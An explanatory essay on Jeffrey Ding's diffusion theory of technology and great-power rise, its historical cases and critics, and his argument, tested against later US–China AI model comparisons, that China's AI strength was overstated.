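# Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion and his doubts about China's AI strength

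## What is Ding's theory of diffusion?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies how new technologies shift economic power between countries. He earned an Oxford doctorate with the thesis *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021) and has worked at George Washington University since 2022. Princeton University Press published his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024, and Georgetown University gave it the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best international relations book of 2024 (Chong 2025, *Technology Diffusion, Not Innovation*). Ding started ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, in 2017 and published *ChinAI #365* in 2026. He told The Wire China, a news magazine, that most of his ideas about why China is slow to spread technology came from Chinese-language analysis.

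Ding's central claim is that a great power gains economic leadership by using certain technologies across its whole economy, and that which country had them first matters much less. Most assessments of a country's technological strength look at patents, scientific papers and research spending. Ding thinks these measures miss the stage at which technology makes a country richer.

### General-purpose technologies and the two capacities

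Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, a concept he takes from economists. These technologies have three features. They keep improving for a long time. They become pervasive, meaning that many industries use them for many different purposes. (Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, it is always to fasten things together.) They also depend on complementary inventions, so most of their value comes only after the industries around them adapt.

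Electricity is the standard example. Before it, one central steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts. An owner who swapped that engine for an electric motor and changed nothing else saved very little energy. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and could redesign the whole plant. This required newly trained workers and power stations, which relied on another invention, the steam turbine. Ding dates the first industrial dynamo to the 1870s and the main boost to manufacturing productivity to the 1920s.

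Ding divides the life of a technology into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion (the spread through the population of users). He defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt advances across its productive processes, whoever made them first. By diffusion he means successful use within the country's own economy, so a firm that buys industrial software but never reorganises around it has made little progress in adopting it.

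Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true. He develops the idea in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), with the Soviet Union after the Second World War as the main cautionary example from history and China as the present-day case.

A country can be better at adopting technology than at inventing it, because adoption depends on openness to trade, workforce skills and the institutions that pass technology between organisations, none of which requires a country to be first. Latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93 per cent of the growth in total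 factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites a study in which research spending and patenting were less closely related to later productivity than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated. The 93 per cent figure supports his argument less than it appears to, because most high-income countries are small and would import most of their knowledge in any case. The share could be a good deal lower for a great power at the technological frontier.

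### From a new technology to economic leadership

The causal chain starts when a general-purpose technology arrives. Ding assumes that no great power can keep it to itself for long, because firms in advanced countries quickly copy or license one another's inventions. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, but the United States later pulled ahead by more than a head start of a year or two can explain. By 1900 it had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, its closest competitor, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's capacity to generate alternating current.

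Ding's explanation is skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a given general-purpose technology. Installing new machines, maintaining them and adapting them to each trade takes large numbers of competent engineers, few of whom will be major inventors. A new engineering discipline often greatly widens the pool because it turns the know-how of a few workshops into something colleges can teach. Mechanical engineering grew up in response to mechanisation, electrical engineering in response to electrification and computer science in response to the computer. For the chemical industry, Ding advises paying less attention to which country had the better chemists and more to which had more chemical engineers.

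With enough such people, firms in many industries adopt the technology and make the complementary changes it requires. Their separate gains add up to higher productivity across the economy. If one great power sustains productivity growth for longer than its rivals, it overtakes them, which Ding calls a power transition.

Ding judges whether a country is a great power by both the size and the efficiency of its economy. He excludes Australia, which had the highest output per hour worked before the First World War, because it was far too small. He also excludes China, which had the world's largest economy during the First Industrial Revolution, because its surplus went to supporting a large and poor population.

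Skills are one of several factors in Ding's theory. He told The Wire China that richer countries generally adopt technology faster, and that common technical standards and strong competition between firms also help. He focuses on skills partly because talent contributes to all the other factors. This focus lets him make comparisons across countries and centuries, but a country could train plenty of engineers and still adopt slowly because its firms are poor or face little competition.

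### The rival view: leading sectors

International relations scholars usually explain a country's rise with leading-sector theory, which grew out of the work of the economic historian W. W. Rostow. The theory holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, first cotton textiles and later railways, steel, chemicals and cars. Ding traces its logic to the economist Raymond Vernon's idea of the product cycle, in which a firm launches a product, sells it at home, then exports it, and loses its monopoly once foreigners learn to make it. Ding says leading-sector theorists treat a country almost as if it were that firm, with a short window in which to collect monopoly profits from the rest of the world and reinvest them.

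Diffusion theory differs from leading-sector theory first on when the gains arrive. Leading-sector theorists think the largest gains come early, while the industry is growing fastest and before imitators catch up. Two scholars compared this to people picking up money scattered on the ground, starting with the big notes. Ding instead compares the process to planting seeds, with the most valuable results appearing only after decades.

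Leading-sector theorists think a country gains its advantage by innovating and keeping a monopoly on the innovation. Ding thinks the decisive phase comes later, when a radical invention becomes an ordinary part of working life. By then, in the leading-sector view, the invention's effect on the ranking of countries is fading.

The two theories also differ on how broad the growth should be. If leading sectors drive it, a handful of industries will account for most of the rise in productivity, whereas if general-purpose technologies drive it, productivity will rise in many industries at once, including old and unglamorous ones.

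The two theories often start from the same inventions, such as electricity, but they differ on others. Cotton textiles and cars count as leading sectors because they were huge industries, but they had no general-purpose uses. Ding counts machine tools as central to America's rise, though they were neither a new industry nor ever close to the largest. The theories also suggest different policies. A government that believes in leading sectors will train elite scientists and try to keep its best technology from leaking abroad. One that accepts Ding's argument will care more about community colleges and services that help small firms adopt new methods. Ding still wants governments to fund their laboratories, and in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, he accepts that research spending and better facilities for top scientists also help adoption indirectly.

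### The limits Ding sets

Ding's theory is narrower than the title of his book might suggest. On a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (*GEP Episode 110 Final Transcript*, 2025), he says his theory does not completely explain why Britain became a great power. He asks how technology, if it played the driving role, gave Britain the lead in productivity. His answer does not rule out other causes, such as coal or empire.

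The theory is about long-run economic growth. Ding told the commission that it has less bearing on prestige, control over global supply chains and military power, where it may be right to put innovation first. He concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into the other kinds, but the growth that makes this possible takes decades. A country that controls a vital component can hurt its rivals within months. Someone worried about the next five years could therefore accept Ding's account of growth and still have good reason to watch who leads at the frontier.

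He also grants, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), that countries strong in one capacity are often strong in the other. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and others struggle to absorb an invention without the unwritten knowledge of the people who developed it. In such cases, a count of patents will rank countries much as Ding would. His theory gives a different answer only where the gap between the two capacities is wide, so applying it depends heavily on measuring adoption well. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews in *Asia Policy* with a response from Ding, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics.

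### Which institutions, and whose politics?

The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding never specifies which training institutions work. They want him to say in advance what makes an institution effective, rather than infer it from the countries that succeeded. Otherwise his explanation may be circular, because he would credit good institutions for a technology's spread while using that spread as evidence that they were good.

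Ding admits that he does not specify the arrangements. He defends this by arguing that their format has changed with each technology, from mechanics' institutes with night lectures in the First Industrial Revolution to computer science degrees in the Third, but their function is still to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. He had said nearly the same in his 2021 thesis.

The reply can answer the charge of circularity, because anyone can count engineers, and the colleges able to train them, before productivity changes. If a country had a wide pool of engineers and the technology still failed to spread, that would be evidence against Ding's theory. But the reply doesn't help a minister choose between night schools, apprenticeships and university departments when nobody yet knows which would best suit the technology, so Wei and Solingen's objection stands on that point.

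Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, finds the argument persuasive but "devoid of politics". He sees no choices or trade-offs in it, because countries either spread the technology or lose out to those that do. Yet even a burst of productivity creates losers, who may fight it. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block a technology on purpose, citing the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. Drezner also doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance.

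Ding offers the beginnings of an answer. He notes that spreading a technology benefits many scattered groups, whereas supporting a leading sector benefits a narrower set. In the roundtable he also suggests, only as an idea to explore, that decentralised systems may be better at building the right training because they can respond as demand for skills shifts. He was firmer with The Wire China, saying that a central AI policy written three years earlier might have been built around computer vision, while large language models would have shaped almost all of one written at the time of the interview. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he credited America's decentralised universities with adapting their teaching to software faster than Japan's more rigid system.

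The suggestion is plausible but has a weakness. Ding's thesis cites Drezner's 2001 argument that technological leaders need decentralised government to keep innovating in leading sectors. If decentralisation helps both innovation and diffusion, it cannot explain why a country would be strong at one and weak at the other unless it helps diffusion more, which Ding has not yet shown.

Scattered winners with small stakes usually lobby badly, so one would expect most governments to neglect this kind of training. Ding does not explain why some have provided it anyway. He told Schneider that vested interests do affect adoption but are hard to measure, and that all advanced economies probably have some. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a comparison between rich countries in the past, but a poor one to leave them out of a forecast, because a general-purpose technology takes decades to pay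 off. In that time a country short of engineers could train them, and whether it does will depend largely on its politics.

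## Does history support the theory, and does AI fit the pattern?

Ding compares diffusion theory with leading-sector theory across three industrial revolutions, looking at when the gains came, where they came from and how broad they were. In his thesis, he also considers two other explanations: that foreign threats push countries to modernise, and that different kinds of capitalism suit different technologies.

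### Britain and mechanisation

Britain overtook the Netherlands and France during the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1780 to 1840. Leading-sector theorists give much of the credit to cotton textiles, which grew extremely fast after British inventors produced the spinning jenny and the water frame in the 1760s. By their account, Britain should have pulled ahead early by profiting from cloth that no one else could make as cheaply.

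The timing doesn't fit. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that industrial output and total factor productivity began to rise steeply only decades after those inventions. Ding attributes the rise to the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanised production through the whole British economy. He told Schneider and Hauser in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (2023) that economic historians have traced Britain's advantage less to inventors such as James Watt than to higher average technical literacy among machinists and early mechanical engineers.

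The delay is strong evidence against the idea that cotton quickly raised growth. It is weaker evidence for the role of engineers, because growth would also have come late if it depended on slowly building up coal mines and canals. Cotton mills were also among the heaviest users of the new machinery, so the cotton and engineering explanations partly overlap.

### The United States against Germany

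By 1914 the American economy had become larger and more efficient than Britain's. Under leading-sector theory, Germany should have been at least as likely to take the lead, since German firms led the world in advanced chemicals. Ding agrees that other countries were ahead of America in invention, and he compares their best research centres to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But Germany never took the lead in productivity across the whole economy.

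Ding traces America's lead mainly to interchangeable manufacture, making each part so precisely that it fits any copy of the product. This required machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American firms applied the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Some of the engineers came from the land-grant universities, public colleges across the country that taught practical mechanical engineering. Even in chemicals, where Germany had the star scientists, the United States gained more by scaling up basic chemical processes in many industries, as Wei and Solingen summarise the argument in Drezner and colleagues.

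Electricity can explain little of this, because its main boost to manufacturing came only in the 1920s, when the United States was already ahead. So the American case depends on counting a method of manufacture as a general-purpose technology, and a critic could say Ding chose that method because it fits the dates. Leading-sector theorists have the same difficulty. In his thesis, Ding lists their disagreements about which industries led in each period.

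### Japan and the overtaking that never came

Britain and America had both new industries and wide adoption, so they fit either theory. Japan in the 1980s had new industries without wide adoption. It had won large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and Ding's thesis shows its leading sectors outgrowing America's from 1960 to 1990. If leading-sector theory were right, Japan should have become the leading economy.

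Many Americans expected that. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, warned in the Washington Post that Japan's economic strength would eventually turn into military power. In a late-1980s poll, more Americans saw Japan as a threat to national security than saw the Soviet Union as one.

Instead, Japan stalled in the 1990s at about 90 per cent of the American level of total factor productivity. Over the same decade the United States widened its lead in the use of computers. Seow, summarising the book, singles out services as the sector that computers changed too little in Japan. Ding attributes Japan's lag to a shortage of software engineers. Japan built centres of excellence at certain universities but had too few ordinary places to train programmers, and it was relatively closed to foreign talent. The United States had a broader set of universities and many immigrants who came to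 study and work in computing.

Wei and Solingen find the Japanese case especially useful because Japan led the industries and still adopted the technology slowly. This is evidence against the idea that an early monopoly makes a country more likely to spread the technology at home, which would make wide adoption a by-product of leading the industry. Japan is also the only one of the three cases in which leading-sector theory makes a clear prediction that failed.

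Japan's case is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for Ding's theory. It shows that dominating new industries is not enough to overtake a rival, but it is much less certain how much faster Japan would have grown with more programmers. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the country's stagnation, which followed the collapse of an enormous property and stock-market bubble.

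### Was Japan simply too small?

David Kang, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at 130 million and America's at 350 million, so Japan would have needed about three times America's income per person to match its total output. China has four times America's population and needs only a quarter of its income per person. Kang also blames Japanese politics and complacency. By his figures, Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019, while governments put off reforms.

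Kang overstates the gap in population. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's. By that figure, Japan would have needed about twice America's income per person, which is less than Kang implies but was still far out of reach.

Ding replies that population is not part of his measure of a great power, and that a large population also costs the state more in welfare and domestic security. Japan was among the top six powers on a combined measure in the 1980s and 1990s. In the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total GDP reached 71 per cent. China's GDP is now around 65 per cent of America's, and China is further behind in efficiency, so Ding concludes that it has further to go than Japan had at its peak.

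His two figures for Japan can't come from the same scale. A country with half of America's people and 85 per cent of its income per person would have an economy about 43 per cent as large, not 71 per cent. The 71 per cent figure makes sense only at the market exchange rates of the time, when the yen was very strong, and the 85 per cent figure only after adjusting for Japan's high prices. The choice of scale matters for China too, because its economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for its low prices. On that scale, China is well past Japan's peak in size but far below it in efficiency.

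The core of the Japanese case still holds, since a small population doesn't explain why productivity stalled. But Ding hasn't shown that a fully computerised Japan would have had a larger economy than the United States, so the missing power transition is a weaker test of his theory than the missing rise in efficiency. His reply also leaves open the possibility that China becomes the largest economy by every measure while remaining much less efficient than the United States. Whether that would count as a power transition depends on how much weight one gives to size, and Ding admits that the category of great powers has no sharp boundary.

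Kang also notes that, according to Ding's own book, rising total factor productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Ding's response does not address this. Some of that rise came from workers leaving farms for factories. Much of the rest probably came from adopting methods that richer countries already used, which is diffusion by Ding's definition. If so, China was good at spreading older technologies for three decades, and an argument that it will be bad at spreading AI needs evidence specific to AI.

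### The Soviet Union and a test across countries

The Soviet Union is Ding's historical case of a diffusion deficit. After the Second World War, it did very well on the usual measures of innovation capacity, such as research spending and the number of doctorates in science and engineering. It could also concentrate resources on a single mission, such as launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But a 1969 CIA report that Ding cites concluded that the country lacked the fast, almost biological processes by which new methods spread elsewhere. Its planned economy never computerised at scale, which Ding connects to stagnant productivity and eventually to the Soviet collapse.

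Ding pairs the Soviet case with that of the United States, which was better at adopting technology than at inventing it during the Second Industrial Revolution. Ranking countries by their scientists would have overrated the Soviet Union and underrated the United States. The Soviet case is good evidence that such rankings can mislead, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a diffusion deficit does on its own, because central planning and heavy military spending damaged the Soviet economy in many other ways.

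The case studies cover only a handful of countries, so *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) adds a statistical analysis of software-engineering education and computerisation across a wider sample of countries. If the theory is right, countries with better systems for training software engineers should also have computerised further. Wei and Solingen value the analysis as a check on whether the argument holds beyond the great powers, and Drezner counts the quantitative evidence in the book's favour.

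The test covers only the link from skills to adoption in Ding's causal chain. It can't show that computerisation then changed which great power led, since most countries are too small to be candidates. Adoption could also have increased skills, because a country with many computers will want more programmers and open more courses to train them.

### Recognising a general-purpose technology in time

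Ding counts AI as the next general-purpose technology. He told EIG (2024), an American think tank, that electric vehicles are important but don't qualify, because their only real use is transport. AI, like electricity, could change how most industries work.

Drezner objects that people can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. He argues that without a way to recognise them beforehand, the contrast with leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference" for policymakers. Green technologies might spread more widely than AI, and they would probably need different institutions to help them spread.

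Ding replies that perfect forecasts are impossible but researchers have found useful early signs. The economist Sergio Petralia collects patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A technology that appears in patents for farm machinery, medical devices and banking software is more likely to be general-purpose than one confined to a single field. Ding also mentions the European Commission's attempt to list "key enabling technologies".

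Ding criticises the use of patents to measure national strength, but Petralia's method uses them to measure the range of fields in which inventors are finding applications. That answers Drezner's claim that nobody can tell in advance, at least once inventors have begun to file patents. It doesn't show how large the economic effect will be or when it will come, which is what a government most wants to know when it chooses between AI and green energy.

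Drezner also worries about the time lag. If a technology takes decades to deliver its benefits, the causes of a power transition are in place long before anyone sees the result, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding points to the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that also subsidises chip factories, as the right kind of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out. He adds that scholars can at least warn leaders against harmful steps, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he thinks applying the theory is the policymakers' job.

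The lag could also be shorter this time. Schneider suggested to Ding that the United States already has a national market, a large venture capital industry and investors who understand how much a new technology can be worth. He was more worried that rapid change would provoke a backlash and restrictive laws. Ding expects delay because a general-purpose technology requires many separate adjustments. When Schneider read him a passage on how ironmakers resisted steel for decades because it threatened their skills and their place in the trade, Ding answered that this was one industry, and that a general-purpose technology sets off the same struggle in every industry it reaches.

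### A marathon or a sprint?

Ding applied this argument to current policy in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for RAND, an American research institute. He writes that national security circles treat the contest with China as an "innovation sprint" that one country will win within a few years by being first to artificial general intelligence. This is a hypothetical AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries work AI into their economies over decades. He repeated the argument in an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, which a blog reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026).

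Most of the paper sets out a US national strategy for AI diffusion. In the 2023 interview, Ding had said that as the country's AI tsar he would pay community colleges to train people to adapt existing models to particular industries, and would give ordinary universities and small firms better access to computing power. He also mentioned proposals for vouchers to help small companies learn new techniques from leading ones. These measures follow directly from his history, since they aim to produce more people like the American mechanical engineers of 1900.

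The sprint view has been very influential in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to focus on slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips. China's government may not see AI as a sprint. A writer for War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, finds little public evidence that Beijing regards an American breakthrough in artificial general intelligence as a serious medium-term threat.

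The case for the sprint is still serious. AI could break Ding's pattern because, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies such as the electric motor, it may help design better versions of itself. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking as rivals copy. Ding assumes that no great power can keep a general-purpose technology to itself for long, but a laboratory that used its best models only internally could get far ahead before anyone else could imitate it.

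AI might also remove the shortage of engineers, the main bottleneck in Ding's theory. Sufficiently capable AI agents, systems that can act on their own, could do much of the work of installing and adapting the technology. A country could then run more copies of them instead of waiting for its colleges to produce engineers. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI's self-replication could become the main driver of its diffusion. The leading country might also turn a temporary advantage into military or cyber power within months. Ding's theory doesn't cover that case, since he limits it to long-run economic growth.

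Other analysts combine the two races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to use AI in the economy and in national security, and argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the end of Ding's sprint as the start of his marathon. Even a country that reaches advanced AI first would gain the benefits gradually and lose some of them to accidents and misuse. A slower country that handled those risks better could end up ahead. This is plausible if the leader's advantage stays modest, but handling risks better would help little against a rival whose AI was improving much faster than everyone else's.

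Faster research would not by itself produce such a rival. A lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its competitors do. If every leading laboratory got a similar boost from its own AI, the gaps between them could stay roughly the same.

Most businesses are still at an early stage with AI agents. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by Deloitte, a consultancy, of companies worldwide that were already using AI. They were moving from pilot projects to use across the firm, but just under a quarter used agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The shares for the whole economy are probably lower, because the survey left out companies that did not use AI. Given Ding's history, one would expect a slow start like this, but one survey can't show whether wider adoption will take years or decades.

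However, slow adoption is weaker evidence against the sprint than it seems. Only a few laboratories have to adopt AI well for it to speed up its own development, and these are full of the people who understand it best. The frontier could move ahead very quickly even if hospitals, builders and small manufacturers took decades to reorganise. But a country whose laboratories had pulled far ahead would still have to get its AI into those workplaces before its economy grew much faster, unless the AI could do most of that work too.

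## Why did Ding tell Congress that China's AI strength was overstated?

Ding had doubted China's strength in AI for years before he made his full case to Congress in 2023. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he disputed the common belief that Beijing directs AI policy from the top. He described ministries, local governments and companies whose interests often conflicted, as his interviewer recalled in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. A month later, in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) contrasted Ding's view that China's AI strength was exaggerated with the common view that the country would soon lead the world.

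Ding testified twice in 2023, in largely the same words, that American analysts overrate China because they ignore the adoption of technology. He spoke to the Commission on 24 February, at a hearing on Chinese education, and to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September, at a hearing on AI and national security. He pointed out that the Commission's 2022 report to Congress used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post that Ding asked the senators to consider how well China was adopting technologies similar to AI, such as cloud computing and industrial software.

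### Splitting the Global Innovation Index

Ding based his main measure on the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ranks countries on many indicators of science and technology. He sorted the indicators into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included indicators that tend to go with wide adoption, such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

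| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

China ranked only about two places behind the United States on innovation but about twenty behind on diffusion. This difference is the core of Ding's argument that the usual assessments wrongly make the two countries look like near equals.

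However, the United States also ranked 15 places worse on diffusion than on innovation, and Ding doesn't think America has a diffusion deficit. A gap of that size may come from the way the index works. The evidence for a Chinese deficit is therefore the 18.4 places by which China's gap exceeds America's, rather than the full 33.4.

The result also depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. Links between businesses and universities help new methods spread, but they also produce inventions, so another researcher could reasonably put them in the innovation group. A few such choices can change the result a lot because the measure is an average of ranks. In a group of ten indicators, a single rank of 120th instead of 20th worsens the average by ten places. Ding could have tested this by moving the indicators that fit both groups from one to the other and seeing whether the gap remained.

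A more serious problem is that a country's size and wealth may affect its scores on the two groups differently. A country of 1.4 billion people is more likely than a small one to have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets. Measures of adoption usually describe the average firm or person, so rich countries score better on them. A large middle-income country would then score much better on innovation than on diffusion, whatever its institutions. Comparing China with the United States can't rule this out, because the United States is both large and rich. A comparison with India or Brazil would be more informative.

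Ding could reply that a few brilliant firms and a weak average are exactly what he means by a diffusion deficit. That fairly describes China in 2020. But he also uses the deficit to predict that China is unlikely to sustain its rise, and that prediction depends on what causes the deficit. A deficit caused by low income should shrink as China gets richer, while one caused by poor training or weak links between organisations could last for decades.

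The data were also old. Ding used the 2020 edition in both testimonies, although the organisation publishes a new one every year. A single edition also can't show whether the gap is growing or closing.

### Older figures on adoption

The supporting figures are older still. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the senators that American firms averaged a cloud adoption rate of over 85 per cent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet, which is how most firms would use AI. This is his most relevant figure on adoption because it covers businesses and a technology that AI depends on, but it was five years old at the hearing.

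He also told both bodies that China ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He cited the *Measuring the Information Society Report 2017* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The report ranked China 83rd for 2016 but 80th for 2017, when the United States was 16th, a gap of 64 places. Ding seems to have compared China's 2016 rank with America's 2017 rank, but the slip makes little difference to his argument.

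A bigger weakness is that the index combines access, use and skills, largely among the general population. ITU notes that the countries at the top also tend to have high incomes per person, so China's low rank partly reflects how many of its people were still poor and offline. The rank is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese factories used industrial software. Ding himself named mobile payments, a consumer technology, as one of the few technologies that China had adopted very widely.

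China's rank in the same table understates how quickly it was catching up with America. On the part of the index that covers use, China's score rose from 4.63 to 5.27 between 2016 and 2017, while America's rose from 7.56 to 7.67. But China climbed only two places, from 71st to 69th, because many of the countries around it were improving too.

### Counting universities and joint papers

Skill infrastructure is central to Ding's theory, and he thought other analysts had misjudged China's. He criticised a report from Harvard's Belfer Center for treating China's huge number of computer science graduates as a sign that the country could spread AI widely. He argued that such counts don't reflect the quality of the teaching.

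He instead proposed a minimum standard, which a university met if at least one of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities met the standard, compared with 29 Chinese ones. This low bar is suitable for counting how many universities have anyone who keeps up with the field. But the count doesn't include how many students each university teaches, and a college can train competent engineers without employing anyone who publishes at such conferences. The mechanics' institutes of industrial Britain, which Ding admires, did not depend on leading researchers.

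Ding also compared the number of AI papers that academics and company researchers had written together. The United States published more than twice as many of these as China did between 2015 and 2019. In 2019, China's state news agency, Xinhua, also listed weak exchange between universities and industry among five shortcomings in the country's AI talent. Still, joint papers and conference authors are measures of research output, which Ding warns against relying on. They show that AI research was more widespread in the United States, but one has to assume that practical skill was too.

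His figures on education spending fit the theory better. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa did, but a far larger share on research and development. This suggests that the government puts innovation ahead of broad training. But Ding told the Commission that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about efforts such as the university degree in AI that China approved in 2018. The first students on that degree would have been graduating at about the time he testified.

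Together, the figures make it likely that China had a real diffusion deficit between about 2017 and 2021. They are much weaker evidence about 2023, and they can't show how fast Chinese firms would adopt large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only in late 2022. On that question, Ding told the senators about research he called preliminary. He thought China had a large "implementation gap" because developers had not yet made the models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. He later developed this argument in *China's AI Implementation Gap*.

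### "Years, not months"

The Senate testimony contains a second claim that is easy to confuse with the diffusion deficit. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". Helen Toner worked at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Jenny Xiao was a political scientist at Columbia. Their claim was about who could build the best models, so it concerned innovation capacity.

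Chinese researchers told the three authors that the country's models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, and the authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Some famous Chinese models had disappointed. The internet company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users found that it made mistakes in basic maths.

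The evidence on chips came from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. Developers trained 17 of them on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three on Chinese-made chips. Some developers also ran short of computing power. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model after little more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a model of similar size. The e-commerce company Alibaba cut a planned 120-day training run to 35 days.

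Censorship was the third obstacle. Developers couldn't reliably control what their models wrote, and the penalties for political mistakes were severe, so Chinese companies had to restrict their products more than American companies did. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

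The article rated Chinese models lower than the study behind it had. In April 2023, Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" Western ones, based partly on the models' size and partly on English-language tests, including one on which a Baidu model had set a record. Two months later, Ding and his co-authors warned readers not to treat size as a sign of quality. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, after the period the study covered, which may explain some of the change. But the evidence for a lag of several years was weaker than the confident wording suggested.

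### How far behind were Chinese models?

The claim was wrong by the best available measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of how capable each model is. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Ding and his co-authors couldn't have known this in June 2023, because researchers can measure such a lag only once the follower catches up, but they could have given a wider range.

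Public opinion changed in early 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) described a varied group of Chinese developers releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas many people had treated DeepSeek as an exception. According to The Decoder, a news site that covered their work, at least a dozen Chinese institutions were producing state-of-the-art models. By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken those of the American company Meta as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

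Estimates from 2026 of the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models vary a good deal. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent. In June, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

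Estimates in months differ even more. In July, Shen (2026) cited analysts who thought a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot could narrow the gap to weeks, in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a figure of two to three months. Mozilla's estimate for Chinese open-weight models is four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the high end, a thread on a technology forum, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, discusses a US government evaluation from May. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could be up to nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

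Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. When all the leading models score close to the maximum on a test, a lag of several months can appear as a 3 per cent gap in scores. The choice of tests also matters. One commenter in the forum thread suggested that DeepSeek's model was well tuned for public tests and did worse on ones its developers hadn't seen. The commenter added that a less charitable reader might distrust a US government result based on tests that only the US government could run.

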